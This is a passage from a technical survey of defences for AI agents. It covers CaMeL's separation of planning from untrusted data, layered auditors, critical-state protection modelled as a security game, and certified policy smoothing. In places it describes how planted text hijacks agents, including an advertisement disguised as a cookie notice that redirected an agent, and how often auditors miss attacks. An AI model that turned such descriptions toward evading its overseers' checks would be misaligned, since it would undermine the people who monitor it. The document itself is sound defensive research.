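CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from giving the agent new commands. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the tool results as variables, which the planner never reads.
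3. A separate model without tools handles steps that require understanding outside text, such as summarising an email.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether security rules allow the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that if planted text reaches the model that has no tools, it can only change the value of a variable. CaMeL's last step is a check before the action takes effect, so CaMeL protects consequential actions as well as the run as a whole.

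*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation without any security rules, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Averaged over five models, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied outside text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. A revised version that passes instructions and outside data separately stopped all 949 attacks on each model.

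CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes agents less useful, because the planner must write the program before any results arrive. On a second benchmark, which tests multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One of these, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack in the AgentDojo tests without CaMeL, so the defence had no measurable security benefit for it in those tests, though stronger attacks might have revealed one.

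The restriction is more severe for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens, so each plan averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved only 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without protection.

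False data can also steer a CaMeL agent towards a harmful branch already in its plan. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to another website.

A check that lets the agent plan as it goes may reduce its usefulness less. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces how each tool call depends on earlier text and checks the result against security rules. The system cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3% and reduced usefulness by only about 1%.

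### Combining the defences

Combining defences can close some of the gaps left by a last-moment check. CaMeL fixes the possible tool calls before any outside text arrives, so planted text cannot add a series of small payments to the plan, however harmless each looks. If a false record selects the wrong branch of the plan, an auditor can still block the resulting action when other evidence contradicts the record. Limiting an agent's memory also helps. OpenAI launched its 2025 agent with memory switched off, which removed one place where planted text could remain until a later request.

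The Trajectory Labs tests offer some evidence that layered defences make attacks less likely to succeed. Automated review of actions in Codex reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Auto mode combines input screening with action checks, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models that used it, although very few had succeeded without it.

If planted text leads an agent to attempt one harmful action in 10% of runs and an auditor misses 14% of these actions, the harm occurs in 1.4% of runs. Multiplying the rates doesn't require assuming that the two defences fail independently, because PAA's 14% miss rate comes from attacks that had already fooled the agent. The calculation would underestimate the harm if the adversary could also test its text against the auditor and keep only what got past both.

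## Dividing protection between critical and ordinary moments

Every way of protecting an agent has drawbacks. Robust training can lower its ordinary reward, an auditor uses tens of thousands of tokens per decision, and users who have to approve every command start approving dangerous ones. The argument for critical-state hardening is that a defender who cannot fully protect every decision should concentrate protection where mistakes do the most harm. Wei and colleagues, who designed the driving defence CARRL on this principle, add that protecting every step equally makes a driving agent needlessly cautious at less critical moments.

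The main objection to concentrating protection on critical states is that if the most critical state is well protected, the adversary will attack the next most critical one. A defender who misjudges which states are critical may also leave the most critical one exposed, whereas protecting all states equally does not depend on that judgement.

### Three states and one unit of protection

Suppose an agent passes through three states, in which a successful attack would make it lose 10, 4 and 1 points respectively. The defender has one unit of protection to divide among them. Giving a state e units of protection reduces an attack's chance of success there to 1 − e, so attacking a state with v points at stake causes an expected loss of v(1 − e). The adversary knows how the protection is divided and attacks once, in the state where the expected loss is greatest.

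| Division of protection | Loss in 10-point state | Loss in 4-point state | Loss in 1-point state | Loss the adversary causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 6.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Everything on the top state | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Best split (0.714, 0.286, 0) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 |
| Best split with the first two states confused | 7.14 | 1.14 | 1 | 7.14 |

If the defender puts all the protection on the top state, the adversary attacks the second. Moving some protection to the second state helps until the adversary gains equally from attacking either, which happens when 10(1 − e) = 4e, or e = 0.714. The third state gets no protection because only 1 point is at stake there even without it.

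A defender who confuses the first two states does worse than one who splits protection evenly. Trying to rank them may still be worthwhile, because a defender who ranks them correctly more than one time in nine loses less on average than with an even split. Confusing the 10-point state with the 1-point state is more serious, since it leaves the top state unprotected and loses all 10 points. A defender who risks this mistake must be right about 47% of the time to match an even split. A defender relying on KataGo's evaluations would have been prone to this kind of mistake, because the Go program often rated its position as almost certainly won until just before it lost.

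A defender who knows which two states matter most, but not their order, can divide the protection equally between them and lose 5 points whichever matters more. Even rough knowledge of which states are critical can thus improve on spreading protection evenly across all states.

The best division also depends on the number of strikes. If the adversary can attack two different states and the losses add up, the best split puts 0.9 of the protection on the most consequential state, 0.1 on the second and none on the third, for a loss of 4.6 points. Against three strikes, putting all the protection on the most consequential state is best, and the loss is 5 points. The split that was best against a single strike would lose 5.71 points against two strikes and 6.71 against three.

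### Guards, airports and neural networks

Police forces face a similar problem when they have fewer patrols than places to guard. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues model it as a *security game* in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009). The defender chooses the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. Los Angeles International Airport was already using a related method to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

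Ten guards can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoid listing them by working with each target's probability of having a guard. Their ORIGAMI algorithm starts with the target the attacker wants most and adds protection until the next target is equally attractive. It then protects both until a third is equally attractive, and continues this way until the guards run out or one target is fully covered. In the three-state example, reducing the top state's expected loss from 10 to 4, to match the second state's, takes 0.6 units of protection. The remaining 0.4 is split between the two, with 0.114 for the first and 0.286 for the second, which keeps them equally attractive and gives the best overall division.

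These games assume that the defender commits first and the attacker then studies the defence. This assumption fits neural policies well, because an adversary can practise on a copy of a policy once its developer has frozen it.

Other assumptions of security games fit an agent's episode less well. In the basic game, the damage depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded. In an episode, an attack in one state also changes what is at stake later. The attacker in a security game can also compare all the targets at once, while an adversary watching an episode may have to decide whether to strike without knowing what is coming. *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Security Games with Dynamic Payoffs* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies targets whose values change over time, such as tourist sites with varying numbers of visitors, which is closer to an episode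 with a few critical moments.

Training also cannot protect one state alone, because the agent uses the same network weights in every state. An update that makes it more robust in one state changes its behaviour in others, so similar states may gain some protection and unrelated ones may lose some. Kiekintveld and colleagues deal with a simpler version of this problem. If an air marshal can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, covering flights 1 and 3 half the time each means covering flight 2 all the time. The planner knows in advance which flights are covered together, but a developer has to train the agent and then measure how its protection changed in other states.

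Many trained policies always respond to the same input in the same way, so an adversary with the weights can check whether a perturbation will work before using it. Partial protection of such a policy makes some perturbations fail, but it doesn't give each one a fixed chance of failing. It is therefore a weaker deterrent than a guard who is present 71% of the time, because attackers cannot tell which days the guard will be away.

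The security-game model suits checks on language agents better. Reviewing one tool call doesn't change how the agent would handle a different request, and a defender can divide a fixed amount of computation among actions. The defender can also randomly choose which minor actions to review, so the adversary cannot know which will be skipped.

### One allowance for the whole episode

Most of the attacks on observations limit the size of each perturbation separately. An adversary that strikes rarely might be able to make larger changes, as noted earlier. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by giving the adversary a total allowance B for the whole episode:

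√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) ≤ B

Here ‖δ_t‖ is the size of the perturbation at step t, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every input value. The adversary can spend the whole allowance on one step or spread it over many. Because the sizes are squared, changing every pixel by 1/255 in 100 images uses as much of the allowance as changing every pixel by 5/255 in four images. The size of the change at each step can matter a great deal. In Pong, the robust agent SA-DQN withstood attacks of 3/255 at every step but not attacks of 5/255.

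Kumar and colleagues' defence, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh random noise to every observation, both in training and in use. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To obtain a guarantee, the developer runs many episodes with the noise but no adversary, and estimates a lower limit p on the probability that the total reward reaches some threshold. Against any adversary with allowance B, that probability is still at least:

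Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table shows the guarantee for two values of p.

| Probability without an attack (p) | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

The guarantee works because noise hides small changes. A perturbation shifts the range of noisy observations the agent might receive. If the shift is small compared with σ, the new range overlaps the old one so heavily that the agent's results cannot change much.

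An adversary that reacts during the episode makes the proof harder, because its later perturbations can depend on how the noise has already affected the agent's actions. Kumar and colleagues show that choosing perturbations at random gives the adversary no advantage, and then that the worst case is no worse than one in which the adversary uses its whole allowance on a single input value at the first step. This worst case is taken over all possible games, including a one-step game they construct in which the bound is exact, so it doesn't imply that the first step is the best time to attack a real agent.

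The guarantee therefore holds no matter when the adversary attacks, and the defender does not need to identify critical states. The guarantee also allows some actions to change. By contrast, a certificate that requires every action to stay the same gives no useful limit on the total reward if it fails at even one step.

### What smoothing can guarantee

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and on the Atari games Freeway and Pong. Their main version of Pong ended when either player scored, typically after about 100 steps. They calculated each guarantee from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Even success in every episode shows only that p is at least about 99.97% at that confidence, so the guarantee drops below one half when B exceeds about 3.4σ.

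The experiment compared the rewards guaranteed for smoothed agents with those that undefended agents earned under a timed attack. The attack used its limited perturbations only at steps where it could induce an action worth much less than the best one. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward against any attack was higher than the undefended agents' actual reward under this one. A version of the attack adapted to smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allowed for. Either the guarantee was too pessimistic for these games or the attack was weak, and the experiment does not show which.

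The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The proof covers games in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent. An adversary therefore needs about 4.6 times the allowance (the square root of 21) to do as much damage in each of 21 rounds as in a single round. Guaranteeing protection against that larger allowance would require 4.6 times as much noise, which is more than the agent can tolerate.

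Small changes to whole images also use up a large allowance. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 uses 0.33, and doing so in 100 images uses 3.3. Guaranteeing a 63% chance of winning against that total, starting from 99%, would require a σ of about 1.65. Noise that strong would obscure the image, because it exceeds the full range from black to white. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, certified SA-DQN's actions in their Pong tests against changes of 1/255 at every step. Policy smoothing is more useful when the adversary's total interference is small but its timing is unknown.

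The later *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates a lower limit on the average reward directly, instead of combining separate limits for many reward thresholds. Its limits were tighter than those of Kumar and colleagues at larger allowances, especially in Freeway. It also provides a guarantee against an adversary that can change a limited number of actions, a limit similar to the attack budget in timed attacks. This guarantee requires the agent to take its worst action with some probability in training and in use, so this protection also lowers reward when there is no attack.

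Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the guaranteed reward of smoothed agents still falls quickly to zero as the allowance grows. Their training method, which aims to increase the allowance an agent can withstand, achieved up to twice the guaranteed reward of earlier methods. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained agents to avoid variable rewards as well as low ones. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed reward, especially for large allowances, but too much made the agents overcautious and lowered it.

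### A fair comparison

The experiments on WocaR-RL and CARRL do not show whether concentrating protection helps, because both differ in several ways from the methods they were compared with. A better test would take one robust training method and vary only how it divides its effort among states. One version would weight all states equally, and another would weight them by value spread, scaled to keep the average weight the same. A third would assign the second version's weights to states at random, to check whether uneven weighting helps regardless of which states get more weight. The test should also include mixtures of equal and concentrated weights, since the best split in the three-state example lies between the extremes.

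Each version should use the same amount of computation for training and choosing its settings. Equal numbers of training steps do not ensure this. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, but PA-ATLA took about twice as long as SA regularisation on HalfCheetah.

After training, the researchers would freeze each policy and train new adversaries against it, with equal effort for every version. The adversaries should have access to the policy's weights and to the formula that marks states as critical, so that they can look for damaging states that the formula ranks low. An attack that used the formula to choose its moments would miss these states.

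The test also needs several attack budgets, such as one strike, three strikes, a quarter of the steps and every step. One set of tests would fix the size of each perturbation, and another would fix the total perturbation, so that an adversary making fewer strikes could make each one larger. If concentrated protection works, its proportional advantage should be greatest against a few strikes and shrink as the number grows. In the three-state example, an even split loses 2.3 times as much as the best split when the adversary strikes once, and twice as much when it strikes three times.

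Researchers should report the reward each defence earns without an attack, and ideally compare versions tuned to earn similar rewards in that setting. Otherwise a defence could seem better because it makes the agent more cautious, as may have happened with CARRL's slower car. They should also report results against the most damaging attackers as well as the average across all attackers, because the ranking of defences can depend on which is used. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, did better than SA regularisation when they averaged results over the most damaging 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when they included more.

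To check whether a defence protects the critical states, researchers need a measure of criticality that the defence did not use in training. If the defence weights states by value spread and the test also selects them by value spread, the test will omit the same critical states that the defence underweighted. In a simulator, researchers could save the episode at many points, force each available action in turn, and let the agent continue undisturbed. Repeating this several times would show how much reward the agent loses from each wrong action. They could then attack the agent in the states where it stands to lose the most and in a random sample of the others, and compare how much reward each version of the defence preserves in the two groups.
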